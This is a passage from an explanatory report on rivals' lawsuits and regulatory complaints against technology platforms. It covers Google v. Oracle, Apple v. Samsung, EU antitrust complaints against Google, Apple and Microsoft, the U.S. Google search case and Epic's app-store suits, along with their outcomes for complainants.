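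A second jury decided in 2016 that the copying was fair use. The Federal Circuit overturned that verdict too in 2018 and ordered a trial on damages. Observers expected Oracle to ask for more than $10 billion, according to the law firm McDermott's *SCOTUS Says 'Fair Use' in Google v. Oracle Copyright Battle*. The Supreme Court took the case before the damages trial and ruled for Google by six votes to two.

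Judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair. The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a summary for members of Congress, sets out how the two sides applied them:

| Factor | Majority (Justice Breyer) | Dissent (Justice Thomas) |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the work | Declarations are functional and far from the core of copyright | Congress protected all code alike |
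| Purpose of the use | Google built a new platform for smartphones | Google used the code commercially, as a derivative of Java |
| Amount copied | 0.4 percent of the Java API's 2.86 million lines | The "heart" of the API |
| Effect on the market | Android did not replace Java, and enforcing the copyright would harm the public | The copying was disastrous for Oracle's potential market |

The justices mainly disagreed about who should benefit from the effort programmers put into learning Java. Breyer thought this effort belonged to the programmers, and Oracle's copyright would become "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs." Thomas answered that a theater company still has to pay for a play after its actors have memorized it. Ochoa replies that audiences enjoy a play for its words, whereas programmers use declarations to perform tasks, much as typists use a standard keyboard.

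Thomas also objected to the majority's worry that Oracle might abuse its power. Law & Crime quotes him pointing out that Google, whose system ran most of the world's phones, had recently received a $5 billion antitrust fine over Android. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which campaigns for business interests, called Google's behavior "predatory infringement." The criticism has some force, because Google could afford to copy first and litigate for eleven years, and a smaller copyright owner than Oracle might have run out of money long before the case ended.

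Oracle's suit was not a sham by any legal test. A three-judge appeals panel ruled for Oracle twice, the government's lawyers advised the Supreme Court to let those rulings stand, and two justices would have ruled for Oracle.

### What the Court left undecided

The Supreme Court had agreed to decide whether copyright covers software interfaces, but left the question open. It assumed the declarations were protected and held that Google had made fair use of them. Ochoa suspects Breyer wanted to go further but could not get a majority.

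A company that copies an interface must therefore still defend itself case by case. The majority relied on Android being a new system for a different kind of device. A competitor that copied the declarations to sell a cheaper substitute for Java on desktop computers would have a weaker argument. But the Court held that judges make the final decision on fair use, and juries only settle disputed facts. Ochoa expects fewer of these cases to reach trial as a result, which would make a weak suit less of a burden on its target.

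### What Google changed

In December 2015, a few months before the second trial, Google announced that the next version of Android would use OpenJDK, a version of Java that Oracle offers under a free license. The license requires anyone who distributes an improved version to share the improvements. Engadget's *Google will strip Oracle's Java code out of Android* (2015) reported that the change seemed to affect 8,902 files. Google said it wanted a common codebase for Java developers, but Engadget found it hard to believe that the lawsuit wasn't a factor.

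Google had other reasons to replace Harmony, the free Java library Android had relied on. The Register recounts that Harmony lost IBM's support after Oracle bought Sun, and that its developers later shut it down. Google would probably have had to replace it eventually, but the lawsuit made a properly licensed replacement more attractive because it could limit Oracle's claims over future versions of Android, though not over the phones Google's partners had already sold.

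The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the license, argued early on that Google could have avoided the dispute by using a free version of Java from the start. That is probably too simple, since OpenJDK was new and incomplete when Google was building Android.

The case did not slow Android down. While the first appeal was pending, Google extended the system to watches, cars and televisions.

### What developers feared, and what happened afterwards

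Software companies had copied one another's interfaces for decades, and Sun had reused older ones in Java. In the 1990s Lotus, which made the leading spreadsheet, sued its competitor Borland for copying its menu commands. An appeals court ruled for Borland, and that ruling stood when the Supreme Court split four to four in 1996. The industry then considered the question of copying interfaces settled.

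After the Federal Circuit's 2014 decision for Oracle, developers feared that they would need permission to write any program that works with someone else's, and that investors would buy the rights to old interfaces to sue over them. Linux, for example, follows the interfaces of the older Unix system, and so do many products built on Linux. Nobody seems to have measured whether these fears led companies to cancel products between 2014 and 2021, so the harm from Oracle's temporary victories remains a plausible guess.

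Since 2021 courts have mostly treated the ruling as one about software:

- **Apple v. Corellium.** Corellium sold a simulated iPhone to security researchers. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that its copying of Apple's operating system was fair use, and drew on the Google decision.
- **SAS v. World Programming.** World Programming made a cheaper program that could run scripts written for SAS's statistics software. The Federal Circuit ruled for it in 2023 because SAS had not shown that copyright protected the elements it was suing over. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2012, in a dispute between the same companies, that copyright does not cover a program's functionality, its programming language or its file formats.
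- **Warhol v. Goldsmith.** The artist Andy Warhol's foundation hoped that the Google decision would help it defend his pictures of the musician Prince, which he had based on a photograph. It lost in the Supreme Court in 2023.
- **Thomson Reuters v. Ross.** Ross, a start-up, used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal database to train a competing AI search tool. In 2025 a judge rejected its fair-use defense and distinguished the Google case, because Ross had not needed to copy the text to reach the ideas behind it. Ross had already closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

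Ross is the kind of small company that economists expect to leave the market when legal costs approach its profits, and a favorable precedent does little to help a defendant that cannot afford to litigate until the case is decided.

Companies still openly copy each other's interfaces. Cloudflare's storage service accepts commands written for Amazon's, and several sellers of AI models, including Google, accept requests in OpenAI's format, so customers can switch with few changes to their software. These companies might have copied the interfaces without the ruling, since the practice is much older, but the ruling makes it harder for an interface's owner to threaten them with a lawsuit.

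### Apple against Samsung

Android was also the target of a patent war. Apple sued Samsung, the largest maker of Android phones, in California in April 2011, and Samsung sued back within days in South Korea, Japan and Germany. An economist writing in Digitopoly's *Smart phone patents and platform wars* (2011) could not recall another platform contest with so many intellectual property disputes. A year later Judge Lucy Koh ordered the chief executives to meet and settle (Belleflamme, *The smartphone patent wars*, 2013), but the companies didn't settle for another six years.

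Apple's main case concerned the iPhone's appearance and some of its touchscreen features:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | A jury awarded Apple $1.05 billion |
| November 2013 | A partial retrial left the total at about $930 million |
| 2015 | An appeals court cut the award, and Samsung paid $548 million |
| December 2016 | The Supreme Court sent $399 million of that back for a new decision |
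| May 2018 | A new jury set the total at $539 million |
| June 2018 | The companies settled on secret terms |

The 2016 decision in Samsung v. Apple was about design patents, which protect how a product looks. The owner of a design patent can claim the infringer's entire profit on the article that copies the design. Samsung argued that the article might be just the phone's front or its screen layout, and the justices unanimously agreed that it need not be the whole phone. They left the lower courts to decide what the article was, and a new jury awarded Apple more for the designs than it had received before.

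In a second case, a jury awarded Apple $119.6 million in 2014 over patents on features such as slide-to-unlock. Apple had asked for about $2.2 billion. The same jury awarded Samsung $158,400. That year both companies dropped their suits outside the United States.

Apple cared more about getting Samsung's products off the shelves than about damages. A preliminary injunction kept one tablet, the Galaxy Tab 10.1, off the American market from June to October 2012, and courts in Germany and Australia also blocked it temporarily. That December, Judge Koh refused to permanently ban Samsung's phones because Apple had not shown that people bought them for the patented features. When Apple won a permanent injunction in the second case in 2016, it covered models that Samsung had largely stopped selling. Samsung had meanwhile designed around some of the patents. For instance, when a user scrolled past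 the end of a list, its phones showed a colored glow instead of making the list bounce.

Like the one-off legal bill in the two-firm model, an award for past sales takes money from the defendant but doesn't make its next phone more expensive to produce. Samsung was earning billions of dollars a quarter from phones during the dispute and stayed the world's largest seller of them. Zhao (2026), in *Patent Litigation as Strategy*, argues that such suits also send a message in other countries, and that an effective strategy uses each one to build a company's credibility elsewhere. On that view, Apple may have gained from showing other phone makers that it would fight, however much Samsung paid.

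### The companies nobody had sued

*The Impact of Patent Wars on Firm Strategy* (Paik and Zhu, 2016) tracked smartphone makers worldwide and found that, as patent litigation intensified, those that were not parties to the big lawsuits gradually shifted their business toward countries with weaker intellectual property protection. The shift was larger among companies with few patents and companies whose home countries had weak patent protection.

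Companies with few patents shifted more toward countries with weak patent protection than companies with many patents did. This fits the explanation that they feared lawsuits, because a company without patents has nothing to sue back with and little to trade in a settlement. Smartphone sales were also growing quickly in many of these countries, so some of the companies would have turned to those markets anyway, but that growth would have attracted companies with many patents too.

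Google and Samsung changed little in response to the lawsuits against them. Google replaced a library and kept releasing Android. Samsung altered some features and lost a few months of American sales of one tablet. Smaller phone makers seem to have changed where they did business even though no one had sued them, so buyers in countries with strong patent protection may have had fewer phones to choose from. Some of the phones kept out of those countries may not have infringed any patents.

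## What happens when rivals complain to the European Commission?

Oracle and Apple sued over Android, while other competitors of Google, including Microsoft, complained to the European Commission. Few complaints get as far as theirs did. In July 2026, thirteen years after they complained, the EU's highest court upheld a fine on Google of more than €4 billion.

### From complaint to decision

Member states can file a formal complaint, and so can any person or company with a "legitimate interest", according to the rule as quoted by Lexploria, a legal research service. In practice this means anyone who can plausibly show that the conduct harmed them, such as a competitor, a customer or a trade association. The complainant has to fill in a form with details of the violation and the market, and attach supporting documents. Anyone can also send the Commission an informal tip, but this gives them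 no rights.

Brook and colleagues describe how the Commission handles a complaint. It aims to tell the complainant within four months what it plans to do. If it takes up the case, it may send the accused company a statement of objections, which sets out the suspected violation. The complainant gets a copy without the business secrets, can comment in writing, and can ask to speak at the hearing if the accused company requests one. A company that joins the case as an interested third party usually gets only a summary.

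If the Commission wants to drop the complaint, it explains why in a letter. The complainant can reply, and can ask to see the documents behind the Commission's view. The complaint lapses if the complainant doesn't reply. Otherwise, the Commission must either change its mind or formally reject the complaint. The complainant can challenge a rejection in the EU's General Court and then in the Court of Justice.

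The Commission has had wide freedom to reject complaints since 1992, when the General Court ruled on a complaint by Automec, an Italian car dealer. It must examine every complaint carefully, but it doesn't have to investigate, and it can turn down a case that matters too little to the EU as a whole. Automec's complaint concerned a contract dispute already before a national court. The Commission can also reject a complaint because another competition authority is handling the matter.

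Between 2009 and 2021 the Commission issued 86 rejections, about seven a year. Those based on a lack of EU interest took a median of 32 months, and the slowest took nine years. About half of complainants reply to the first letter saying that the Commission intends to reject their complaint, so 86 rejections imply that it tried to drop roughly 170 complaints, or 13 a year. Complainants challenged 21 of the rejections in court and won twice. Brook and colleagues note that even when a complainant wins, the Commission has rejected the complaint again.

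From May 2004 to August 2024, the Commission adopted 225 decisions that found a violation or made a company's promises binding, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). That is about 11 a year, but the total includes cartel cases, which often come to light because a member confesses in return for a lower fine. The share of complaints that succeed is therefore smaller than these two figures suggest.

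Under the Digital Markets Act, which has bound the largest platforms since March 2024, the Commission designates companies such as Apple and Google as "gatekeepers" for particular services. The act bans gatekeepers from certain practices outright, so the Commission does not have to define a market or show that the conduct harmed competition, as it would in an antitrust case. A competitor can report a violation, but it has no right to a reply or to a decision it could challenge in court.

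### How long does a complaint take?

| Complaint | Commission's decision | Time taken | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundem about Google's search results, November 2009 | €2.42 billion fine, June 2017 | 7 years 7 months | Upheld in September 2024 |
| FairSearch about Android, March 2013 | €4.34 billion fine, July 2018 | 5 years 4 months | Upheld at €4.125 billion in July 2026 |
| Spotify about Apple's App Store, March 2019 | €1.8 billion fine, March 2024 | 5 years | Apple appealed in May 2024 |
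| Slack about Microsoft Teams, July 2020 | Binding promises and no fine, September 2025 | 5 years 2 months | No appeal by Microsoft |

These are well-known cases against very large companies, so they may have taken longer than most. Sun's complaint about Microsoft also took just over five years to lead to the 2004 decision. Winning complainants therefore wait about twice as long as losing ones.

Delay makes a complaint less valuable, but often not by enough to deter a large company. The complaint in the earlier example cost $300,000 and was worth $1 million on average. If the rival changes its conduct five years later, the complaint is still worth about $620,000 at a 10 percent annual discount rate. A start-up that is losing customers may fail before the rival's conduct changes.

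The European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025) attributes part of the delay to the growing volume of digital evidence and long disputes over which documents are confidential. Its options include showing the whole file to a few of the accused company's outside advisers and making it easier to order a company to stop a practice while the investigation continues. The Commission used that power once in the first twenty years under the current rules, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. *Evaluation of the framework for antitrust enforcement* (2022), from the European federation of consumer organizations (BEUC), also asks for "more immediate results".

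### Did the complainants gain any business?

Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2006. Almost immediately, Google's filters pushed it so far down the search results that few people could find it. The Raffs complained to the European Commission in 2009. A French legal search engine and Ciao, a comparison site that Microsoft owned, also complained.

The case nearly ended in a settlement. Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, negotiated three sets of promises with Google. In February 2014 he was ready to accept the third, which would have given competitors space next to Google's own shopping results. He then had to write to the complainants, about twenty by then, to explain why he meant to reject their complaints. Their replies contained new arguments and evidence, and that September he abandoned the deal.

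His successor, Margrethe Vestager, fined Google in 2017 for showing its own shopping service at the top of the page and demoting competing ones. The Commission found that traffic to some competing sites had suddenly dropped by 85 percent in Britain and by up to 92 percent in Germany. Google responded by letting other comparison sites bid against its own for the advertising spaces above the results, which was similar to the offer the complainants had defeated.

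Foundem closed in 2016, a year before the fine. Some of its competitors have done better in national courts, because judges there cannot contradict a Commission decision that a company broke the law. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to the German comparison site Idealo and €107 million to the owner of another such site. Google said it would appeal. The Raffs were still seeking damages in Britain fifteen years after they complained.

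**FairSearch**, a lobbying group whose members included Microsoft, Oracle and Nokia, accused Google of giving Android away below cost and using it to spread Google's apps. As with Netscape's complaint about Microsoft's free browser, the part about a low price failed, but much of the rest succeeded. According to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026), the Commission found that phone makers had to install Google's search app and the Chrome browser to get a license for certain other Google apps, and that Google restricted the development of alternative versions of Android. In 2022, the General Court threw out a finding about Google's revenue-sharing deals and reduced the fine. It is still the largest antitrust fine in the EU's history, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU top court upholds record 4.1 billion euro Google fine*.

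The members of FairSearch gained little from the Android decision. Microsoft had nearly abandoned its phone business by 2018. Google began to charge phone makers in Europe for its apps, reportedly up to $40 a phone, and from 2020 it showed new Android users a choice of search engines. At first competitors had to bid for a place on that screen, and small ones complained that the auction favored whoever earned the most from each user. Google made places on the screen free in 2021. Google still handles about nine in ten European searches.

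Spotify complained to the European Commission about Apple's fee of up to 30 percent on subscriptions sold inside iPhone apps, and about its ban on music apps telling users that they could subscribe for less on the web. *Apple Responds to EU's Decision to Narrow Antitrust Case Prompted by Spotify* (2023) reports that the Commission narrowed the case to the ban, which it called "detrimental to users", and let Apple keep the fee.

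After the fine, Apple changed its rules so that music apps in Europe could mention other ways to pay and link to them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Challenges $2 Billion EU Antitrust Fine Over Spotify Complaint* (2024). Apple also asked for a commission on sales made through those links, and Spotify settled for showing its prices without a link. This helps Spotify somewhat, but Spotify was already Europe's biggest music streaming service, and it had little commission left to save because it had stopped selling subscriptions inside its iPhone app in 2016.

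The Digital Markets Act extended what Spotify had won to every kind of app. The Commission opened an investigation into Apple's restrictions in March 2024 and fined the company €500 million thirteen months later. *Apple Ordered to Change App Store in Europe Again* (2025) reported that Apple then had until June 2025 to comply or face further penalties. Apple contested its status as a gatekeeper and lost, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple's actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026). Several of the act's other bans cover conduct from earlier cases, including ranking one's own services above a competitor's. Lawmakers had learned about these practices largely from the complaints. The resulting rules may be the complainants' most lasting achievement, although they came too late to help Foundem.

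**Slack.** Microsoft added Teams, its program for workplace chat and video calls, to its Office subscriptions in 2017. In 2020 Slack, which sold a competing chat program, complained that Microsoft was forcing Teams on millions of customers. Within five months, Slack agreed to sell itself to the software company Salesforce for $27.7 billion.

In 2023 Microsoft began to sell Office without Teams in Europe for €2 a month less, but the Commission thought that was too little. Microsoft eventually promised:

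- to sell versions of its office suites without Teams, at a discount of between €1 and €8 a month
- to let customers with long contracts switch to those versions
- to help competing programs work with Office
- to let customers take their data out of Teams.

Most of the promises last seven years, and those about data and compatibility last ten. By September 2025 Teams had more than 300 million users, and companies that had relied on it for years had little reason to move to Slack for a discount of a few euros a month. The promises are also less useful than a fine to competitors who want compensation, because the Commission accepted them without deciding whether Microsoft had broken the law.

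In all four cases, the complainants' market had changed before the decision came. A complainant's surest gain is money from the target, which it can keep even if the courts later overturn the Commission's decision. The chip maker AMD complained about Intel in 2000. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009, and six months later Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle all their disputes. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024, but AMD kept the settlement money. Since the annulment, the Commission has imposed a smaller fine for part of the conduct.

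### Microsoft and Google call a truce

Microsoft filed a complaint against Google with the European Commission in 2011. It also owned Ciao, a price-comparison site that had complained about Google, and supported FairSearch, a coalition of Google's rivals that filed a complaint of its own. Google was fighting Microsoft over patents during the same period.

In September 2015 the two companies dropped about twenty patent lawsuits against each other. In April 2016 they agreed to withdraw their complaints to regulators around the world and to try to settle future disputes privately first. Microsoft said its legal priorities had changed. It had a new chief executive and was selling more of its software to people with Android phones.

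The truce did little to help Google in the cases already under way. By then the Commission had sent it statements of objections about shopping and Android. It fined Google over shopping in 2017, Android in 2018 and advertising contracts in 2019, although the General Court annulled the 2019 fine. Other complainants stayed in the cases, as some had in the case against Microsoft.

The truce may have mattered more for the complaints it prevented. For five years, two companies that knew each other's business in detail had agreed to try to keep their grievances from the authorities. Outsiders cannot tell which violations, if any, they left unreported. The agreement lapsed in 2021, and the next dispute was about cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power from a provider instead of buying their own machines.

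### The cloud complaints

In 2019 Microsoft changed its licenses so that customers generally had to pay more to run its software on certain competitors' clouds than on its own cloud, Azure. The French provider OVHcloud complained to the Commission in 2021. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers that also included Amazon, did the same in November 2022.

CISPE settled with Microsoft in July 2024, less than two years after it complained. Microsoft reportedly paid about €20 million toward CISPE's costs and promised the European members a product that would let them offer Microsoft software on terms closer to Azure's. In return, CISPE withdrew its complaint and agreed not to support similar ones. The deal excluded Amazon, Google and the Chinese provider Alibaba. Google had reportedly offered CISPE's members a package worth €470 million, mostly in software licenses, if they kept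 the complaint going.

Google filed its own complaint that September, claiming that customers paid up to five times as much to run Microsoft's server software on a competing cloud as on Azure. A month later Microsoft publicly accused Google of organizing a new lobbying group, the Open Cloud Coalition, and using smaller European companies as its public face. In November 2025 the Commission began to examine whether Azure and Amazon's cloud, Google's two largest cloud competitors, should be subject to the Digital Markets Act. Ten days later Google withdrew its complaint, saying the new inquiry would deal with the problem.

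### Does a private settlement serve the public?

The main argument for the CISPE settlement is speed. Small providers got an offer in under two years, while a decision would probably have taken five, and some of them might have gone out of business by then. Their customers may also have gained a cheaper way to run Microsoft's software outside Azure.

But anyone who used Amazon's or Google's cloud kept paying the higher prices. The Commission never ruled on the complaint, so the public cannot tell whether Microsoft's licenses were illegal. If they were, the settlement let Microsoft keep most of the benefit and pay only the complainants best placed to embarrass it. Otherwise, Microsoft paid €20 million to end a nuisance complaint. The terms were also hard for outsiders to enforce. Microsoft did not deliver the promised product as planned, and the two sides agreed on a different licensing arrangement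 in 2025.

The Teams case also ended in a deal, but with the Commission rather than with Slack. The Commission published Microsoft's offer, asked competitors and customers to comment, and then accepted an improved version. The terms are open to any customer in Europe. If Microsoft breaks a promise, the Commission can fine it without first proving the original violation, as it did when Microsoft failed to show users a browser choice screen. Deals of this kind take longer than private settlements and pay the complainant nothing, but they are much better for everyone else.

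A private settlement harms a Commission investigation most when the complainant settles early, because the Commission loses the complainant's knowledge of the market. It does the least harm when the Commission already has its evidence and continues the case, as it did after the 2016 truce. The Commission can continue without a complainant, but it has more cases than its staff can handle, and a case is easy to close once the complaint is withdrawn.

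### Does the system favor rivals over consumers?

Apple argued that its $2 billion EU antitrust fine served Spotify rather than consumers. It called Spotify the fine's biggest beneficiary, and said that Spotify had met with the Commission more than 65 times and held more than half of the European market. According to *Apple is challenging its $2 billion EU antitrust fine* (2024), Apple maintained that the investigation had failed "to uncover any credible evidence of consumer harm". Many American critics make a broader version of this argument. A competitor that sues in the United States must show antitrust injury, whereas one that complains to the Commission needs only a legitimate interest. The Commission also doesn't have to prove that prices rose. Xinhua reports that in the Android case it was enough that Google's terms were "capable of restricting competition".

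The Commission has long answered critics by saying that it cares about "protecting an effective competitive process and not simply protecting competitors", in the words of its 2009 guidance on dominant companies. In its view, consumers lose when a dominant company shuts out competitors, even if nobody can yet measure the loss in prices. In Apple's case, though, it said that some iPhone users had paid more for music subscriptions because of Apple's rules. It also argues that it could not find violations without complainants.

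The Commission's record mostly supports the view that it does not simply serve the companies that complain. It rejects far more complaints than it pursues, and it dropped the parts of Spotify's and FairSearch's complaints that would have benefited them most. BEUC, a consumer organisation with no competing product to sell, also took part on the complainants' side in both the Google Shopping and Apple cases.

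The critics have a stronger argument about which cases the Commission looks at. A formal complaint takes lawyers, economists and years of patience, so the problems the Commission prioritizes tend to be those that hurt a well-funded company. Holmes (2025), in *Call for evidence regarding the revision of Regulation 1/2003*, written with the environmental law group ClientEarth, argues that the EU interprets "legitimate interest" too narrowly. On that view, the remedy for rivals' influence is to let more people complain.

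The Commission is considering abolishing complainants' right to a formal rejection decision, but it may also give complainants and other interested parties the same rights once a case is open, including a copy of the charges. Equal rights would help consumer groups and competitors who join late. Holmes and ClientEarth support them but strongly oppose abolishing the right to a rejection decision. Without that right, Almunia could have accepted Google's offer in 2014 without having to answer the complainants, and Google would probably never have paid the €2.42 billion.

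## What have rivals' complaints and lawsuits achieved against platforms in the United States?

The FTC owes a complainant much less than the European Commission does. A company that wants the FTC to investigate a competitor can write a letter or ask for a meeting. The agency doesn't have to reply, and the complainant has no right to see the charges or comment on them. Suing the FTC over a refusal to act is almost hopeless, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should generally leave such decisions to the agency.

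The FTC's general policy is to keep complainants' names confidential, and it rarely confirms an ongoing investigation. Confidentiality helps a company that depends on the competitor it is complaining about, as Digital depended on Intel's chips. The protection may end if the FTC sues, because the complainant's executives may then have to testify. Many complainants give up confidentiality earlier by going to the press, since publicity is one of the few ways to pressure an agency that can ignore them.

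If the staff take up a complaint, the commissioners can authorize them to demand documents and testimony. The staff lawyers eventually recommend suing, settling or closing the case, and the agency's economists make their own recommendation. The commissioners then vote. The public normally doesn't see either recommendation.

### The FTC's Google investigation

Google confirmed in June 2011 that the FTC was investigating it. The companies pressing for action included Microsoft, the review site Yelp and the travel company Expedia. Microsoft and Expedia also belonged to FairSearch, the lobbying group that later complained to the European Commission about Android.

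In August 2012 the FTC's lawyers sent the commissioners a 160-page report on Google. It stayed secret until March 2015, when The Wall Street Journal obtained every other page, which the FTC had released by mistake. The lawyers concluded that Google had done "real harm to consumers and to innovation" and recommended suing over three practices. The agency's economists advised against suing.

| Complaint about Google | FTC lawyers, 2012 | Commissioners, January 2013 | Later court cases |
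|---|---|---|---|
| It ranked its own services above competitors' | Don't sue, though it was a close call | Closed the case | A judge rejected a similar claim by several states in 2023 |
| It copied reviews from sites such as Yelp and threatened to drop those that objected from its search results | Sue | Accepted a promise to let sites opt out | Not part of the government's search case |
| It made it hard for advertisers to manage campaigns on Google and Bing together | Sue | Accepted a promise to stop | States lost a related claim in 2024 |
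| It signed exclusive contracts with websites that used its search box | Sue | Took no action | The government won over other exclusive contracts in 2024 |

All five commissioners voted to close the part of the investigation about search rankings. They thought Google had changed its results mainly to make them more useful, and that the harm to competitors was a side effect. After the leak, some critics accused the commissioners of overruling their lawyers. The commissioners had followed the lawyers' advice on rankings, but settled for much less than the lawyers wanted on the other three practices.

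The two promises were also weak, because Google made them in a letter rather than a court order and they lasted five years. In 2017 Yelp told the FTC that Google was still copying its photos. The same year, the European Commission fined Google for favoring its own shopping service, the kind of conduct the FTC had decided not to challenge.

### The search case

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and a larger group of states followed in December. They mainly targeted Google's payments to Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to be the default search engine. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021.

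Competitors testified at Google's trial in 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had been willing to lose up to $15 billion a year to make Bing the default on Apple's devices, and that the idea that users freely choose their search engine was "bogus." Google answered that Apple had picked the better product. Judge Amit Mehta agreed that Google's search engine was the best, but ruled in August 2024 that its payments for default placement had illegally protected its monopoly by keeping competitors from getting enough searches to improve their own results. He relied heavily on the 2001 decision against Microsoft.

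The 2011 complainants had less success with their own grievances. Before the trial, Mehta threw out the states' claim that Google had designed its results page to hurt sites such as Yelp and Expedia. In 2024 he also rejected a claim that one of Google's advertising tools had treated Microsoft's ads unfairly. Yelp filed its own suit against Google a few weeks after the 2024 ruling.

### What OpenAI and Perplexity asked for, and what they got

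In April 2025 the court held a second trial to decide on remedies. By then the rivals with most to gain were AI companies.

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT at OpenAI, testified that OpenAI asked Google in 2024 to sell it access to Google's search results, and that Google refused. Turley said ChatGPT was still years away from answering most searches with its own technology. He also said OpenAI would want to buy Google's Chrome browser if the judge forced Google to sell it.

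Dmitry Shevelenko, an executive at the AI search company Perplexity, said that Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity the default assistant on its phones but that a contract with Google prevented it. Perplexity publicly opposed breaking up Google but offered $34.5 billion for Chrome that August, while the judge was still deciding.

Mehta's ruling of September 2025 left Chrome with Google. He ordered Google to:

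- stop making exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and its Gemini app
- give qualified competitors a copy of part of its search index and some data about how people use its results
- sell those competitors search results and search advertising for up to five years.

Google may still pay to be the default, though Mehta later limited such contracts to one year.

OpenAI and Perplexity gained a chance to get the data and search results they wanted, because Mehta counted AI companies among Google's possible competitors. They also gained the right to compete for space on phones. But OpenAI's success had weakened the argument for harsher remedies. Mehta wrote that AI chatbots had changed the course of the case, and he considered their makers better placed to challenge Google than traditional search companies had been for decades.

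The data's value to rivals depends on details that the parties are still disputing. Google has accused the Justice Department and the states of demanding measures that go beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but bar Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that without such a ban, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole ruling overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle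 Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

The government won a second case against Google, over the tools that websites and advertisers use to trade ads. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order a sale of that business. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found Google guilty and left it with its "competitive weapons." Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The Justice Department and the FTC are now 0–3 in trying to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third defeat was the FTC's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram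 and WhatsApp.

### Epic sues Apple and Google

Epic Games makes the video game Fortnite and runs its own app store. In August 2020 it deliberately broke Apple's and Google's rules by letting players pay it directly, which avoided the usual 30 percent commission. Both companies removed Fortnite from their stores, and Epic sued both the same day. Epic accused each company, in much the same terms, of forcing developers to use its store and payment system and overcharging them for both.

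| | Epic v. Apple | Epic v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, September 2021 | A unanimous jury, December 2023 |
| The market | Mobile game purchases on iPhones and Android phones together | Android app stores, and payments inside Android apps |
| Federal antitrust claims | Epic lost | Epic won |
| The order | Apple must let apps link to other ways to pay | Google must carry competing app stores and let developers use other payment systems |
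| Position in December 2026 | Before the Supreme Court | In force, under the judge's supervision |

Market definition explains much of the difference. Epic argued that apps for iPhones were a market of their own, in which Apple had no competitors. Gonzalez Rogers decided that Apple competed with Google for mobile game purchases, and that Epic had not shown Apple to be a monopolist there. The jury in the Google case found that Android was a separate market. An appeals court let both results stand because the trials had produced different evidence about how the two businesses work.

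Google's conduct was also harder to defend than Apple's. Apple had never allowed other app stores on iPhones, whereas Google advertised Android as open and then paid to keep it from being open. The jury heard that Google had made deals with phone makers and game companies that discouraged competing stores. The judge, James Donato, told jurors that they could hold Google's deletion of internal chat messages against it. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Ryan Whitwam of Ars Technica, who also thinks Google's attempts to hide its conduct hurt it. Awkwardly, a company that partly opens its system can face more legal risk than one that keeps it closed.

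### Apple's 27 percent fee

Epic won only one claim against Apple, under California's unfair competition law. Judge Gonzalez Rogers issued a 75-word order that stopped Apple from banning links to other ways to pay but, as the Federalist Society notes, did not mention commissions. The order took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear Apple's appeal. Apple then charged 12 to 27 percent on purchases made through such links and restricted how the links could look (IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026)).

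On a $10 purchase inside an app, a large developer would pay Apple $3. If the customer instead followed a link to pay outside the app, the developer would pay Apple $2.70, plus perhaps 30 cents to a card processor. The link saved nothing, so few developers had any reason to offer one.

In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for breaking her order. She barred it from charging any commission on these purchases and from controlling how the links looked, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Within days Spotify added links to its American app, a bigger gain than it had won from its five-year complaint in Brussels.

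An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but ruled that Apple deserved "some compensation" for the use of its technology (Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025)). In August 2026 Apple proposed fees of 15 percent for most apps ($1.50 on the $10 purchase), 10 percent for certain programs and subscription renewals, and 5 percent for small developers. The fee would be zero under another approach the appeals court suggested, which would cover only Apple's direct costs (MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent* (2026)).

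The two companies are now fighting over the evidence for those figures. Epic told the court in November that Apple had withheld more than 99 percent of the 122,884 documents found in a search for relevant files, according to an AppleInsider article quoted in *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026). Apple says the withheld documents are not relevant.

The question before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026) is whether a judge may hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't mention the conduct at issue. If Apple wins, it may recover the right to charge for the period when it collected nothing, or at least to set its own fee again. Other companies would also learn that they can comply with an order on paper while using a fee to defeat its purpose. But a win for Epic would leave companies less sure what an order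 forbids. The justices declined Apple's request to also consider limits on how far a judge's order can reach beyond the parties to a case.

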